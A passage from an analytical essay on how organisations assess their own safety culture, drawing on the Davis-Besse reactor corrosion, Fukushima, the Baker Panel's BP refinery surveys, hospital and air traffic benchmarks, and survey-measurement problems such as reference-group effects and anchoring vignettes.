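Other industries show links of a similar size. Morrow and colleagues summarise three meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies:

- Clarke (2006) found a correlation of 0.22 between safety climate and accidents in 25 studies that looked back at past accidents, and 0.35 in six that followed people forward in time.
- Christian and colleagues (2009) found 0.39 between an organisation's climate and safety outcomes, from six studies.
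- Beus and colleagues (2010) found 0.24 between an organisation's climate and injury rates, from 11 studies.

In every case a better climate went with fewer accidents or injuries. Morrow and colleagues calculate that climate accounts for 5 to 15 percent of the variation in accident and injury rates. The correlations behind these percentages are higher than the 0.20 that Guldenmund gives for Clarke's review, probably because they include a correction for unreliable measurement. The correction estimates how strong the link would be if the measurements contained no random noise. This is reasonable for research, but a safety manager has to work with survey results that still contain the noise.

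*How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) calls climate "a robust predictor of safety outcomes" based on such meta-analyses. That is reasonable if "robust" means only that studies repeatedly find the link.

Low survey scores may also sometimes follow injuries rather than precede them, because people who have just seen a colleague get hurt are likely to rate their workplace lower. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than its climate predicted injuries, and that the link weakened when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. An organisation that repeats its full assessment only every two or three years may therefore be relying on an outdated result.

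The biggest difficulty is that these meta-analyses mostly measure ordinary accidents and injuries. Workers who believe that managers care about safety may well wear gloves and hold the handrail, and so have fewer injuries, but that doesn't mean anyone has inspected the blowout preventer. In the nuclear study, worker injuries were the only measure that didn't correlate significantly with the overall survey score in either year, although the score did correlate with several measures of how the plant was running.

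The nuclear study comes closer to testing whether surveys predict disasters, but an unplanned shutdown is far less serious than a meltdown. Testing this directly is nearly impossible. Suppose sites have on average a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, and sites in the lower half of the survey scores have twice the risk of the others. Researchers would need to observe about 70 disasters to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. With 63 sites, this would take more than 1,000 years.

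Correlations between sites also can't reveal a danger that staff at all 63 overlooked, just as agreement within one plant can't reveal an error that its staff share.

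## What do outside reviewers find, and what do they miss?

Outsiders may recognise a danger that a plant's own staff overlook, provided they don't think about the plant in the same way as the staff. The three main kinds of outside review for nuclear operators are visits by the IAEA, reviews by people from other nuclear companies, and assessments by a regulator.

### Experts by invitation

An operator can ask the IAEA for an Independent Safety Culture Assessment (ISCA). According to the IAEA's *ISCA review mission*, at least two safety culture experts visit for two to three weeks. They use the same five methods as a self-assessment team and compare the result with the IAEA's normative framework and safety standards. The experts discuss their findings with senior managers throughout the visit and deliver a detailed report soon afterwards. The IAEA usually returns 18 to 24 months later to review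 progress.

The IAEA's *OSART Independent Safety Culture Assessment (ISCA) Guidelines* (2016) link these assessments to the agency's Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART), which examine more generally how a plant is run. An OSART report can also go to a government. World Nuclear News' *Rosenergoatom completes its first corporate OSART mission* reports that a team gave the Russian operator a draft to respond to, and that the final version was due to go to the Russian government within three months.

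The IAEA calls acting on an OSART report's recommendations "entirely discretionary" for the operator, and warns that a mission is no substitute for an exhaustive assessment of a plant's safety. Most operators seem to act anyway. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews* gives agency figures showing that, by the follow-up visit, operators have resolved or made satisfactory progress on more than 95 percent of the issues. This is good evidence that operators take the visits seriously, but the figure covers only problems that the reviewers noticed.

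### Colleagues from other plants

The American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Ideastream Public Media (2002) calls INPO's authority "quasi-regulatory" because the industry granted it. After an incident, INPO sends plant operators a confidential report, partly to encourage the industry to police itself and avoid tighter federal rules.

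INPO also evaluates each American plant about every two years. Its staff and practitioners borrowed from other companies typically spend a couple of weeks watching people work and questioning them, and the results go to the chief executive of the company that runs the plant. A poor rating can raise that company's insurance premiums. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded in 1989 after Chernobyl, organises similar reviews worldwide, roughly every four years.

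Operators can be frank with peers who won't publish what they learn. But nobody outside the industry can easily compare a peer review with what later went wrong at the plant. INPO's report on the corrosion at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant, became public in November 2002 only because somebody leaked it, and INPO had written it after the event.

### Inspectors with power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has full-time resident inspectors at American plants and can order a plant to shut down. It examines culture most thoroughly at plants whose performance has seriously declined. Under an NRC (2022) procedure, inspectors decide whether such a plant may keep operating. They evaluate a culture assessment that the operator has obtained from a third party, and also carry out their own. For these assessments, the NRC tells inspectors to look for unwritten rules of behaviour, using interviews,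 structured observation, documents and case studies.

British practice relies more on the operator. The ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, expects operators to use both self-assessments and independent assessments of culture in their periodic safety reviews, which look at least ten years ahead. Its inspectors then judge whether these assessments are good enough.

People are likely to be more guarded with an inspector who can close their plant. The IAEA warns that fault-finding assessments tend to make organisations defensive and capture only the shallow part of the culture. People can also be guarded with a review panel that lacks a regulator's powers. Boeing's lawyers, for example, briefed employees before the FAA's expert panel interviewed them.

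### How inspectors judge somebody else's culture

Most guidance on assessing safety culture is for organisations that assess themselves. Svensson (2010) found so little about inspectors that he interviewed 13 of them at a European civil aviation authority for his Lund University thesis, *How Do Inspectors Assess Another Organization's Safety Culture?*

The inspectors used the idea of safety culture to examine the informal side of an organisation, particularly how closely people's actual work matched the official description. For example, an airline might have a thorough procedure for shift handovers while its mechanics just exchange a few words in the car park. The inspectors had no single standard method and did not treat safety culture as a separate checklist item.

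Comparing an organisation's procedures with its practice seems a good way to find problems that members no longer notice, because an inspector can see a mismatch even if nobody complains about it. But it fails if the procedure and the practice contain the same mistake, because there is then no mismatch to see. Svensson's study relied on inspectors' accounts of their own work at one authority, so it can't show whether their judgements were right.

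### The hole in the reactor lid

On 5 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle, one of the tubes that carry control rods through the reactor's lid. As they withdrew their equipment, the nozzle tipped sideways because the steel around it, which should have been more than six inches thick, had corroded away. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), by the US Congress's auditors, compares the cavity to a pineapple. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick was holding back the reactor's cooling water, and it had begun to bulge. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

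The cause was boric acid, which pressurised water reactors like Davis-Besse's have in their cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. When a nozzle cracks, water escapes and turns to steam, leaving the acid on the lid. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* identifies two beliefs shared by the industry and the regulator. Both thought that acid on a hot lid would dry into crystals and do little harm, and that routine inspections would find a leaking nozzle well before the lid was in danger. Groups of plant owners made the second argument to the NRC in 1993, and the NRC agreed, although it encouraged the owners to develop better ways of detecting leaks.

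Tests had shown that acid from a leaking nozzle, if it stayed wet, could eat through about four inches of steel a year. Some NRC staff knew this, but most did not. At that rate, the acid would get through the lid in about 20 months, less than the two years between refuelling shutdowns. Confidence in inspections therefore depended on the belief that the acid would be dry.

Before 2002, several groups inside and outside the plant had some of the evidence, as the NRC task force later established:

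| Who looked | What they had to go on | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Plant engineers | Acid on the lid at the 1996, 1998 and 2000 shutdowns, some of it rust-coloured | Dry acid on a hot lid would cause little corrosion |
| The plant's quality auditors, 2000 | A written report on the cleaning, but not the lid or the videos of it | Engineers had shown "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning it thoroughly |
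| Third-party reviewers | A long history of leaks, and a valve that acid had corroded | They noted the problems but did not connect them |
| The company's Nuclear Review Board, 2001 | Air coolers that kept clogging with acid | There was an active leak, which the staff already knew |
| The NRC's senior resident inspector, 2000 | The discovery of acid on the lid | The plant would deal with it properly |
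| The NRC's regional office | About three years of daily reports that often mentioned clogged coolers or filters | Davis-Besse was a "good performer" |

The auditors' praise was badly mistaken. The cleaners had left acid on the lid, and somebody had removed their equipment after one day without consulting the engineer in charge. One manager admitted that the schedule influenced the decision not to finish.

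The NRC's good opinion of the plant made it harder for the agency to discover its mistake. GAO found that because inspectors considered the operator a good performer, they inspected less and asked fewer questions. Regional managers were also busy with plants they considered worse. A plant could therefore keep an undeserved reputation for years, because the people who might have corrected it were focused on other plants.

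Some people at Davis-Besse were less blind to the danger than others. In 1998 boric acid had completely dissolved one of the nuts on a valve at the plant and most of another. A plant engineer presented the lessons at an industry workshop in May 2001, including that red or brown deposits meant serious corrosion, and finished with the slide "May your boric acid always be white!" Someone also raised a concern about how thoroughly workers had cleaned the lid in 2000, but the plant's employee concerns programme apparently never processed it. Deception also contributed to the mistake that the regulator, the NRC, made in late 2001. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, admitted in 2006 that employees had made false statements to the NRC during those months, and it paid $28 million.

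A discovery at another plant finally led people to look. In early 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some nozzles, which could make them break off. The NRC asked similar plants to check their nozzles by the end of the year, but nobody was looking for a hole in the lid. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its planned shutdown in the spring, and the two sides settled on mid-February.

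### What the culture consultants found afterwards

The company promised an independent evaluation of its safety culture as part of its plan to restart the reactor. For Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003), four consultants worked at the site for about two weeks in February 2003. They conducted 88 interviews and more than 50 observations, and 661 of the 830 permanent staff completed their survey.

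The consultants concluded that the five characteristics in the IAEA's framework were "not yet clearly evident" at Davis-Besse, although staff gave the plant a high overall score for "attention to safety". One reason was that managers rated attention to safety higher than other staff did. A team that had only the overall score would have missed this gap and could have reported good news. The National Academies reported that other research consistently found a similar gap, but the consultants had used this survey at other nuclear plants and said that such a difference was not typical there. Someone who knew only Davis-Besse could not have told whether the gap was unusual.

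The reviewers observed that junior people rarely volunteered information or challenged an assumption in meetings with senior managers, but talked more when those managers were absent. This would have been hard to learn from a questionnaire. Many employees said that raising safety issues had never been a problem at Davis-Besse, and most believed the problem was getting them resolved.

The plant's record on ordinary workplace injuries was among the best in the American nuclear industry. As at Texas City, people could learn very little from this record about the equipment that was failing.

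These findings are credible, but the consultants had read the company's own investigations of the corrosion before they arrived. By the time they visited, most of the plant's managers had changed and its staff had been working long hours for six months or more. Their evaluation can't show what the same team would have found in 2000. They might well have noticed that the plant was poor at learning from other plants, which was one of their conclusions in 2003. As experts in organisational behaviour, they would have been less likely to ask whether the acid on the lid was dry.

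The Davis-Besse reactor restarted in 2004. The NRC later reviewed 20 third-party assessments of the plant, along with other evidence, and in 2009 it was satisfied that FirstEnergy had fixed the organisational problems.

### Fukushima and the unthinkable accident

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and knocked out nearly all its electrical power. Three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for a wave of about 6 metres.

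The IAEA's 2015 report on the accident describes a widespread assumption in Japan that nuclear plants were so safe that an accident on this scale was unthinkable. Operators accepted this, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it. Under official design guidelines in force since 1990, for example, designers did not need to consider a long loss of both mains and backup power, because one or the other was expected to be repaired soon. A plant that assessed itself against these guidelines would have passed, and a regulator checking that assessment would have agreed.

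Foreign reviewers also missed the problem. In 2007 an IAEA team judged that Japan's nuclear safety agency was effectively independent of the government body that promoted nuclear power, although both belonged to the same ministry. But in 2012, after interviewing more than a thousand people, an independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It said the regulators had come to serve the industry they were supposed to supervise.

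There is evidence for two different explanations, collusion and a shared blind spot. In 2008 TEPCO's own calculations showed that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach the site. Managers doubted the earthquake scenario behind the figure and asked for more study instead of building defences. So the tsunami was an unheeded danger, at least for the people who had seen the calculation. The belief that power would soon return looks more like a shared blind spot, since the government's experts had written it into the guidelines.

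In his preface to the English version of the commission's report, chairman Kiyoshi Kurokawa went further and called the disaster "Made in Japan". He traced it to national habits such as "reflexive obedience" and a reluctance to question authority. Gerald Curtis, an American political scientist who specialises in Japan, replied in the Financial Times that people still choose how to act, and that blaming culture was a cop-out because nobody has to take responsibility if culture explains everything.

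I find Curtis's argument more convincing. The Onagawa plant, run by another Japanese company, was closer to the earthquake and shut down safely, largely because its builders had put it on higher ground. At Davis-Besse, American operators and regulators agreed on a comfortable assumption for nine years, and Japanese culture played no part. National habits may make it harder to speak up, but a small profession in which everyone relies on the same studies can develop a blind spot in any country.

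Assessors who study only the operator can easily miss this. Long before Fukushima, the IAEA advised anyone assessing an operator's culture to examine at least its dealings with the regulator, its head office and the organisations that support it. The agency has since published *Guidelines for Safety Culture Self-Assessment for the Regulatory Body* (2019), although a regulator that examines itself faces the same difficulty as a plant that examines itself.

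### Knowing where to look

Replacing insiders with complete strangers would not obviously improve an assessment, because insiders know where the evidence is. The NRC task force identified the facts that someone at Davis-Besse would have had to combine to realise that the nozzles were leaking and the lid was corroding. Cooling water had been leaking for years from an unknown source, something made of carbon steel was rusting, and workers had found large acid deposits on the lid at three shutdowns in a row, which the plant had explained poorly.

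A visiting reviewer with an even, independent chance of coming across each of these facts would have only a one-in-eight chance of learning all three. The plant's engineers had access to all the evidence but thought they could explain it. The NRC's resident inspectors, though outsiders, also knew most or all of it by 2000 and accepted much the same explanations.

A reviewer from another plant falls somewhere in between. Peers know which records matter and can tell a good excuse from a bad one, but they probably learned the profession's assumptions from the same courses and manuals as the plant's employees. The invented plant in the earlier survey example had a true level of 2.5 and a shared error of 1.2. Suppose 0.8 of that error comes from beliefs common to the whole industry and 0.4 from the plant itself. Its employees rate it 3.7 on average, while peers who share only the industry's beliefs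 would rate it about 3.3, no matter how many of them took part.

Reviewers from a different field might share no error, but their individual errors would be larger because they understand the plant less well. One might give a rating of 1.5 and another 3.5. An average of many such ratings could be accurate, but a plant is unlikely to invite 50 reviewers from outside the field. A mixed team is more practical because the outsider can ask why everyone is relaxed about the rust, and the peer knows which technical report is supposed to justify it.

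### Independent of what?

When organisations describe a reviewer as independent, they often mean that the reviewer works for somebody else. At least three kinds of independence are involved:

- Independence of money: the organisation doesn't pay the reviewer and can't withdraw future business.
- Independence of career: the reviewer's promotion, next job and reputation don't depend on the people under review.
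- Independence of assumptions: the reviewer did not learn to think about the danger in the same way as the people under review.

Financial and career pressures matter most when a reviewer has seen a problem and must decide whether to report it. A consultant may soften a conclusion to get the next contract, and an official who hopes to join the industry may stay silent to avoid making enemies there.

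To find a shared blind spot, it matters most that a reviewer doesn't share the organisation's assumptions. A reviewer who thinks that dry acid is harmless will report that the lid is fine, even if they are financially independent. Davis-Besse is good evidence of this. The NRC's inspectors did not work for FirstEnergy and had far more power than any consultant, but they shared its belief about the acid. The consultants who came in 2003 worked for the company but still wrote a critical report. In DNV GL's self-assessment, the people who reached different conclusions were psychology students working on the company's own project.

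The other two kinds can still affect what people believe. People accept a convenient assumption more easily when they could lose a contract or a career by questioning it, and after a few years they may sincerely believe it. This was probably part of what happened at Fukushima. A regulator that depends on an industry for its information and its officials' future jobs has little reason to look for people who think differently.

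Outside reviewers can also come to share the assumptions of the people they review. The NRC official who supervised the Davis-Besse inspectors regularly asked the plant about its leaks and received plausible explanations. Anyone who works with the same people long enough, including an embedded assessor at an AI developer, will hear many such explanations and may stop questioning them. The NRC limits how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant, which reduces the influence of friendships but does less about beliefs common to every plant.

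A plant can easily ask reviewers who pays them and where they used to work, but finding out what they take for granted is much harder. One inexpensive check would be to have the reviewers and the plant's managers separately write down, before the visit, what they think could cause a disaster and what evidence would reassure them. If the two lists are nearly identical, the plant should probably invite someone else as well.

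## Can comparison with other organisations reveal what members cannot see?

An organisation can also get an outside view by comparing its survey results with those of organisations that do similar work. If people at two similar refineries give very different answers to the same question, the difference must have a cause, even though neither workforce can see its own mistakes.

### What a gap between two sites can show

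In the earlier survey model, a plant's average rating is its true level (T) plus the industry's shared error (I) and the plant's own (L). Subtracting one plant's average from another's gives:

(T₁ − T₂) + (L₁ − L₂)

Comparing two organisations in the same industry cancels out the error common to that industry. The remaining gap between them comes from a real difference in safety, a difference in local errors, or both, and managers would want to know about either.

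The invented plant's rating of 3.7 included a local error of 0.4. If a sister plant controlled its hazards just as badly but had no local error, its employees would rate it 3.3. With 400 answers from each plant, chance would almost never produce a gap of 0.4.

Managers could easily misread this gap, because the plant with the extra mistaken belief has the higher score. A company that inspects only its low scorers would visit the other plant, so it should also inspect plants whose high scores nobody can explain.

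### BP's five refineries

After the Texas City explosion, the CSB urged BP to commission an independent review of safety culture at its US refineries. James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, chaired the panel. Its ten other members included a trade union safety expert and a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, surveyed employees and contractors at all five refineries in May 2006. The panel found no suitable questionnaire about process safety, so it wrote one with 65 statements. Of the 10,298 people eligible, 7,451 (72 percent) took part.

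The questionnaire was new and nobody outside BP had answered it, so the panel could not tell whether BP's refineries were better or worse than its competitors'. Instead, it compared BP's refineries with one another and compared workers in different jobs within each refinery. It also set its own standard. In an ordinary workplace survey, 60 percent favourable answers might be good, but because this survey was about catastrophic accidents, the panel thought managers should pay attention once about 20 percent of a group answered unfavourably.

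The table gives the percentage of each group who disagreed with a favourable statement.

| Statement and group | Cherry Point | Carson | Whiting | Texas City | Toledo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The culture encourages people to raise process safety concerns (operators) | 1 | 8 | 9 | 23 | 30 |
| After an incident, managers care more about correcting hazards than about blame (operators) | 7 | 16 | 25 | 46 | 50 |
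| I can challenge refinery management on process safety without fear (operators) | 14 | 21 | 16 | 43 | 52 |
| The same statement (contractors) | 45 | 35 | 46 | 32 | 49 |

The Cherry Point column makes it hard to believe that operators everywhere complain about blame, as a manager at Toledo might have concluded from the last column alone. Texas City's results may have been worse than usual because its workforce answered 14 months after the explosion, but that doesn't explain why Toledo's operators were even more negative.

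The comparison showed how unusual Toledo was, but BP already had evidence of the refinery's problems and had not heeded it. A company audit in 2002 had found a strong perception there that production and cost came before safety. In 2004 consultants wrote that safety as a value "does not exist" in the refinery's leadership and organisation.

One result from Texas City looks more like something people had stopped noticing. Among its maintenance managers, 61 percent agreed that workers sometimes worked around process safety concerns instead of reporting them, compared with 7 to 21 percent at the other refineries. The managers at Texas City knew about the practice, but someone who had spent a whole career there might have thought every refinery worked that way.

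The refineries rank differently on their contractors' answers. According to the panel, Cherry Point had the strongest culture of the five, yet 45 percent of its contractors did not think they could safely challenge management. Texas City did best on this measure. A single score for each refinery would have hidden this difference.

The refineries differed partly because they had different histories. Cherry Point and Carson had belonged to another oil company, ARCO, and their better cultures largely dated from before BP bought them. If BP had built all five refineries and trained all their managers, the survey might have found much smaller differences, and the panel would have had less to investigate.

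The Baker Panel found tolerance of serious departures from safe practice, and apparent complacency about serious risks, at all five refineries. It relied on interviews, documents and technical reviews as well as the survey. At Whiting, only 9 percent of operators doubted that the culture encouraged people to raise concerns. That good score did not reveal a problem that technical consultants found there, which was pressure trapped behind several rupture discs on a tower. These discs are meant to burst before the pressure in the tower gets too high, but pressure on the far side can stop them from bursting in time. Every quarterly log for the previous two years had recorded the problem at seven of the eight discs.

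The panel published its questionnaire, so other companies could have used it to build up the missing benchmark. *The impact of the BP Baker report* surveyed 384 subscribers to a process safety mailing list two years later. Respondents believed the panel's findings applied to other plants too, but said few organisations had used the questionnaire.

### A benchmark made of volunteers

American hospitals have an outside benchmark. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the US government, publishes a survey of patient safety culture and lets hospitals submit their results free of charge. The latest edition of AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database*, from 2024, covers 445 hospitals and more than 280,000 staff. Each hospital gets a report comparing its results with those of the other hospitals.

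The current survey has 40 items, and AHRQ combines 32 of them into ten measures. Teamwork and support from supervisors were among the highest-scoring measures in 2024. According to AHRQ, 68 percent of respondents rated patient safety in their own unit as "excellent" or "very good". If only 50 percent do so at one hospital, its managers have good reason to find out why, but managers of a hospital at 68 percent learn only that it is typical.

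The database may not even be typical of American hospitals. Its 445 hospitals make up 7.2 percent of the national total, and AHRQ acknowledges that they chose to take part, so the results may be biased. Suppose that in half of all hospitals 70 percent of staff give a high rating, and in the other half 50 percent do, so the national average is 60. If the better half are three times as likely to submit their results, the database average will be 65. A hospital at 62 would then appear below average despite being above the true average. The bias could also run the other way if hospitals with problems are more eager to get a free report.

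The results also come from different times. For the next edition, hospitals could submit any survey they carried out between July 2024 and June 2026, according to *June 1 to 19 Share Your SOPS Hospital Survey Results* (2026), a notice from the hospital association HASC.

### Air traffic control in 17 countries

EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, began working on safety culture after a runway collision at Milan's Linate airport in 2001 and a mid-air collision near Überlingen that killed 71 people in 2002. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, EUROCONTROL borrowed its approach from the nuclear industry and then adapted it.

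*Safety sans frontières* (Reader, Noort and colleagues, 2015) analysed questionnaires completed by 10,717 staff at air traffic organisations in 17 countries between 2011 and 2013. The final questionnaire had 19 statements on six topics, including whether people could safely report incidents. These are the average scores on incident reporting, where a higher score is more favourable.

| Region | Operational staff | Managers | Gap |
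|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Europe | 4.08 | 4.17 | 0.09 |
| Western Europe | 3.23 | 3.42 | 0.19 |
| Eastern Europe | 3.00 | 3.37 | 0.37 |
| Southern Europe | 2.26 | 3.55 | 1.29 |

In southern Europe, managers gave higher scores than managers in the west or east, but operational staff gave by far the lowest. A southern manager who looked only at other managers' answers would have been reassured.

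The gaps between managers' and controllers' scores are probably better evidence than the scores themselves. If people in one region tend to avoid the top of a scale, both groups there should do so, and subtracting one group's score from the other's will mostly cancel the effect. This habit would not easily explain a gap of 1.29.

Response rates also differed between countries, with 22 percent of staff answering in one and 98 percent in another. The 22 percent may have been the most worried employees or the most loyal ones, and their answers don't show which.

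Reader and colleagues did not name the countries. They feared that publishing a low score would bring political pressure, and that organisations would respond by hiding problems or encouraging staff to give favourable answers. This seems sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking the scores against each country's safety record. The researchers collected no data on safety outcomes, and they warn that a lower score does not necessarily mean air traffic control is unsafe.

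In EUROCONTROL's *The Future of Safety Culture in European Air Traffic Management* (2021), seven of the participating organisations described what they had gained from the programme. Their answers ranged from help with known problems to a change in culture. These are the organisations' own opinions, so they share the weakness of any self-assessment.

### Tall compared with whom?

A comparison can mislead even if everybody answers honestly, because people in different places may have different ideas of what is normal. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002) call this the reference-group effect in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* They give the example of two countries, one where the average man is 5 feet 8 inches tall and another where he is 6 feet tall. A man of 5 feet 9 in the first will feel slightly tall, while a man of 5 feet 11 in the second will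 feel slightly short, so a questionnaire asking "Are you tall?" would rank them in the wrong order.

The researchers examined 76 published comparisons of East Asians and North Americans on questionnaires about individualism and collectivism, which is roughly how far people put their own goals or their group's goals first. Most scholars expected East Asians to be more collectivist, but only 42 of the comparisons came out that way and 34 came out the other way, which is no better than chance. Yet when they showed one of these questionnaires to 14 academic specialists on Japan, most of them expected the difference scholars usually predict on every one of its 23 items.

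The specialists might have shared a stereotype, as other psychologists had suggested. Heine and colleagues therefore tested their explanation on people who knew both cultures: 27 Canadians who had taught in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. When the researchers told participants whom to compare themselves with, the expected differences grew larger. This is good evidence that the choice of comparison affects the answers, though it doesn't prove that the specialists were right about Japan.

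More recent research suggests that the reference group effect is not universal. Kusano and Jami (2025), in *What's Wrong With the Reference Group Effect in Cross-Cultural Research?*, used two large international surveys in which people rated their own social and economic status. People in richer countries rated themselves considerably higher on average. If people had compared themselves only with their compatriots, average ratings should have had little to do with national wealth.

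I suspect safety is more like Heine's examples than like wealth. Most people have some idea whether their country is rich, because they see other countries on television and meet people who have lived in them. An operator who has worked at one refinery for 20 years may never have seen how another refinery investigates a leak. If their own refinery ignores small leaks, one that investigates half of them could seem excellent.

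National culture raises a similar difficulty. Noort, Reader and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between national culture and safety culture*, surveyed 13,616 air traffic staff in 21 countries. Safety culture scores tended to be lower in countries where people were less comfortable with uncertainty. Safety culture may be weaker in those countries, or people there may answer more cautiously, and a correlation can't distinguish between the two.

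Reader and colleagues suggest comparing countries with similar neighbours. This makes the comparison fairer but can make it less useful for finding a blind spot, because neighbours are more likely to share the same assumptions. If a company compares its refinery only with refineries that have the same owner, training and history, few of the differences it finds will be misleading, but it may not find many.

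### Does the same answer mean the same thing?

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if people with the same real view give the same answers whichever group they belong to. Two bathroom scales lack this property if one starts at zero and the other at two kilograms, even if both show an extra kilogram when somebody picks up a one-kilogram bag. Either scale can track one person's weight, but two people who use different scales can't tell who is heavier.

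Reader and colleagues tested for this by comparing eight groups, made up of managers and operational staff in each of the four regions. A given difference of opinion changed people's answers by about the same amount in every group. But when the researchers also required every group to have the same starting points, an index of how well the model fitted the data, on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.90 to 0.75. They had decided beforehand to treat a drop of more than about 0.01 as a worse fit. When they required equal starting points only among managers, the index fell only to 0.88, so most of the problem lay with operational staff.

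The researchers still concluded that the questionnaire worked reliably across countries. That is reasonable for the questionnaire's structure, but it is not a sound basis for ranking controllers' scores because, given how they set up the test, the drop could reflect real differences between regions, different readings of the questions, or both. Later in the paper, they wrote more cautiously that future research would examine "how, and whether," one country's results could serve as a benchmark for another's.

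A perfect result wouldn't rule out a shared error either. The test can detect when people at one plant interpret a single question more generously than people at another, because that question will be out of line with the rest. But if they are equally generous on all the questions, every score rises together, and the test can't distinguish this from a better safety culture.

### Two plants that both choose 4

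Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of imaginary cases that everybody rates on the same scale as their own. They show what people mean by each number. In an invented example, employees at Plant A and Plant B both rate their own plant's attention to safety as 4 out of 5. They then read this description:

"When production is behind schedule, the plant skips some of its monthly tests of the emergency shutdown system and catches up later."

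Employees at both plants rate their own plant 4, but those at Plant A also give the described plant 4, while those at Plant B give it 2. So people at Plant A think their plant is about as good as one that skips tests, while people at Plant B think theirs is clearly better.

A second description makes the comparison more precise. Suppose it describes a plant that never skips a test and stops production if one fails, and that both workforces give it 5. An analyst can then put the plants on a common scale:

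| Position | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Below the plant that skips tests | | |
| Level with the plant that skips tests | ✓ | |
| Between the two described plants | | ✓ |
| Level with the plant that never skips tests | | |
| Above the plant that never skips tests | | |

Asking people to judge a described plant as well as their own works only if they are equally strict with both and all understand the descriptions in the same way. Loyal employees may excuse problems at their own plant that they would criticise elsewhere.

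Vignettes correct for differences in how people use the scale, but not for ignorance of the facts. Suppose Plant B's contractor has been signing off shutdown tests without doing them, and nobody at the plant knows. Its employees would still rate the described plant 2 and their own plant 4, even though their own is worse. The correction would then make Plant B look better than Plant A for no good reason.

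For a safety assessor, Plant A's rating of the vignette may matter more than the corrected score. A workforce that gives 4 to a plant that skips shutdown tests probably doesn't think those tests matter much, and that could be a basic assumption nobody had stated. The method can reveal such an assumption only if whoever writes the vignettes thinks to mention the tests, which is a good reason to have people from another site write some of the vignettes.

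### The IAEA's objection

The IAEA holds that self-assessment results make sense only in relation to the organisation that produced them, and that cultures cannot be compared directly. The same behaviour can mean different things at different plants. Silence in a meeting may mean that people are afraid, or that they have already settled the matter informally. A ranking would treat both cases alike. It would also encourage managers to improve their position in the table instead of learning about their own plant. Reader and colleagues had the same worry about naming countries.

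These are good objections to league tables, but an organisation that looks only at itself cannot discover the part of an error that all its members share. Workers at a plant where everyone keeps quiet in meetings may sincerely describe the silence as efficiency, and may never wonder about it until they see a plant where people interrupt the manager.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if organisations use comparisons to raise questions. EUROCONTROL's researchers followed their surveys with workshops where staff explained the results, and these sometimes clarified why people had answered as they did. Toledo's managers could have asked Cherry Point to describe, step by step, what happened after its last near miss, and compared that with what happened after their own. They wouldn't have needed to decide whether 30 percent at one refinery meant exactly the same as 30 percent at another.

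### Whose norms?

The IAEA does accept comparison with a written normative framework. The framework doesn't depend on other plants' scores, so it stays the same even if every plant gets worse and the industry average falls.

According to World Nuclear News, the IAEA began combining several of these frameworks in 2016 because organisations were struggling to comply with different sets of guidelines. The resulting Harmonised Safety Culture Model draws on frameworks from the IAEA, the operators' associations WANO and INPO, and government institutions in Finland, Japan and the United States. It lists behaviours such as taking individual responsibility for safety and having a questioning attitude, but the IAEA says it is not a checklist.

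The participants paid particular attention to gaps between the existing frameworks. This comparison was useful because if the Finnish framework included a topic that the American one left out, the Americans had a reason to reconsider. But it could only reveal topics that at least one framework included. All the frameworks came from the nuclear industry and the bodies that regulate or advise it. These organisations can share a mistake, as they did before Fukushima.

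However, once everyone uses the same harmonised model, nobody can learn from the differences between frameworks. The IAEA planned to use the model in its independent assessments as well, so a plant's own team and the visiting experts may look for and overlook the same things. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it seemed. An organisation could keep some of the old variety by occasionally assessing itself against another industry's framework.

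### An error that every site shares

Comparing sites doesn't reveal an error they all share, however many take part, because the average contains the same error as each site's score. The Baker Panel noted that BP "was not alone" in judging process safety by injury rates. If the panel had been able to survey refineries at other companies that also did this, BP's would have looked normal. Similarly, if staff at all 445 hospitals underrate a particular danger, each hospital's report will compare one overconfident score with the average of 444 others.

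Comparison between industries can sometimes reveal a blind spot. Someone from nuclear power might ask why a refinery uses its count of sprained ankles to estimate the risk of an explosion. But survey scores become less comparable the more two industries differ. Air traffic controllers don't work with rupture discs as refinery staff do, so the difference between the two groups' average ratings wouldn't be meaningful.

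## Which records and tests do not depend on members' opinions?

Comparisons of survey scores still rely on what people say about their own workplace. An organisation can also look for evidence that does not depend on what its members believe, such as a patient's letter, the date of a valve's last test, or a count of doctors who disinfected their hands. Its own staff can collect nearly all of this, so a self-assessment need not consist of asking members what they think. But someone still has to choose what to collect and decide what it means, and a shared assumption can affect both decisions.

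### Complaints from patients

Hospitals have unusually good evidence from outsiders, because patients see their own care from start to finish and often write long letters when it goes wrong. Gillespie and Reader (2018), in *Patient-centered insights*, analysed 1,110 complaints from across England and sorted the problems by type, stage of care and harm. The average complaint contained 1.87 problems, and 23 percent of the problems involved major or catastrophic harm.

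The letters shed light on three "blind spots", meaning parts of care that hospitals find hard to monitor:

- problems when patients enter or leave the health system
- failures that build up from many small problems in different places
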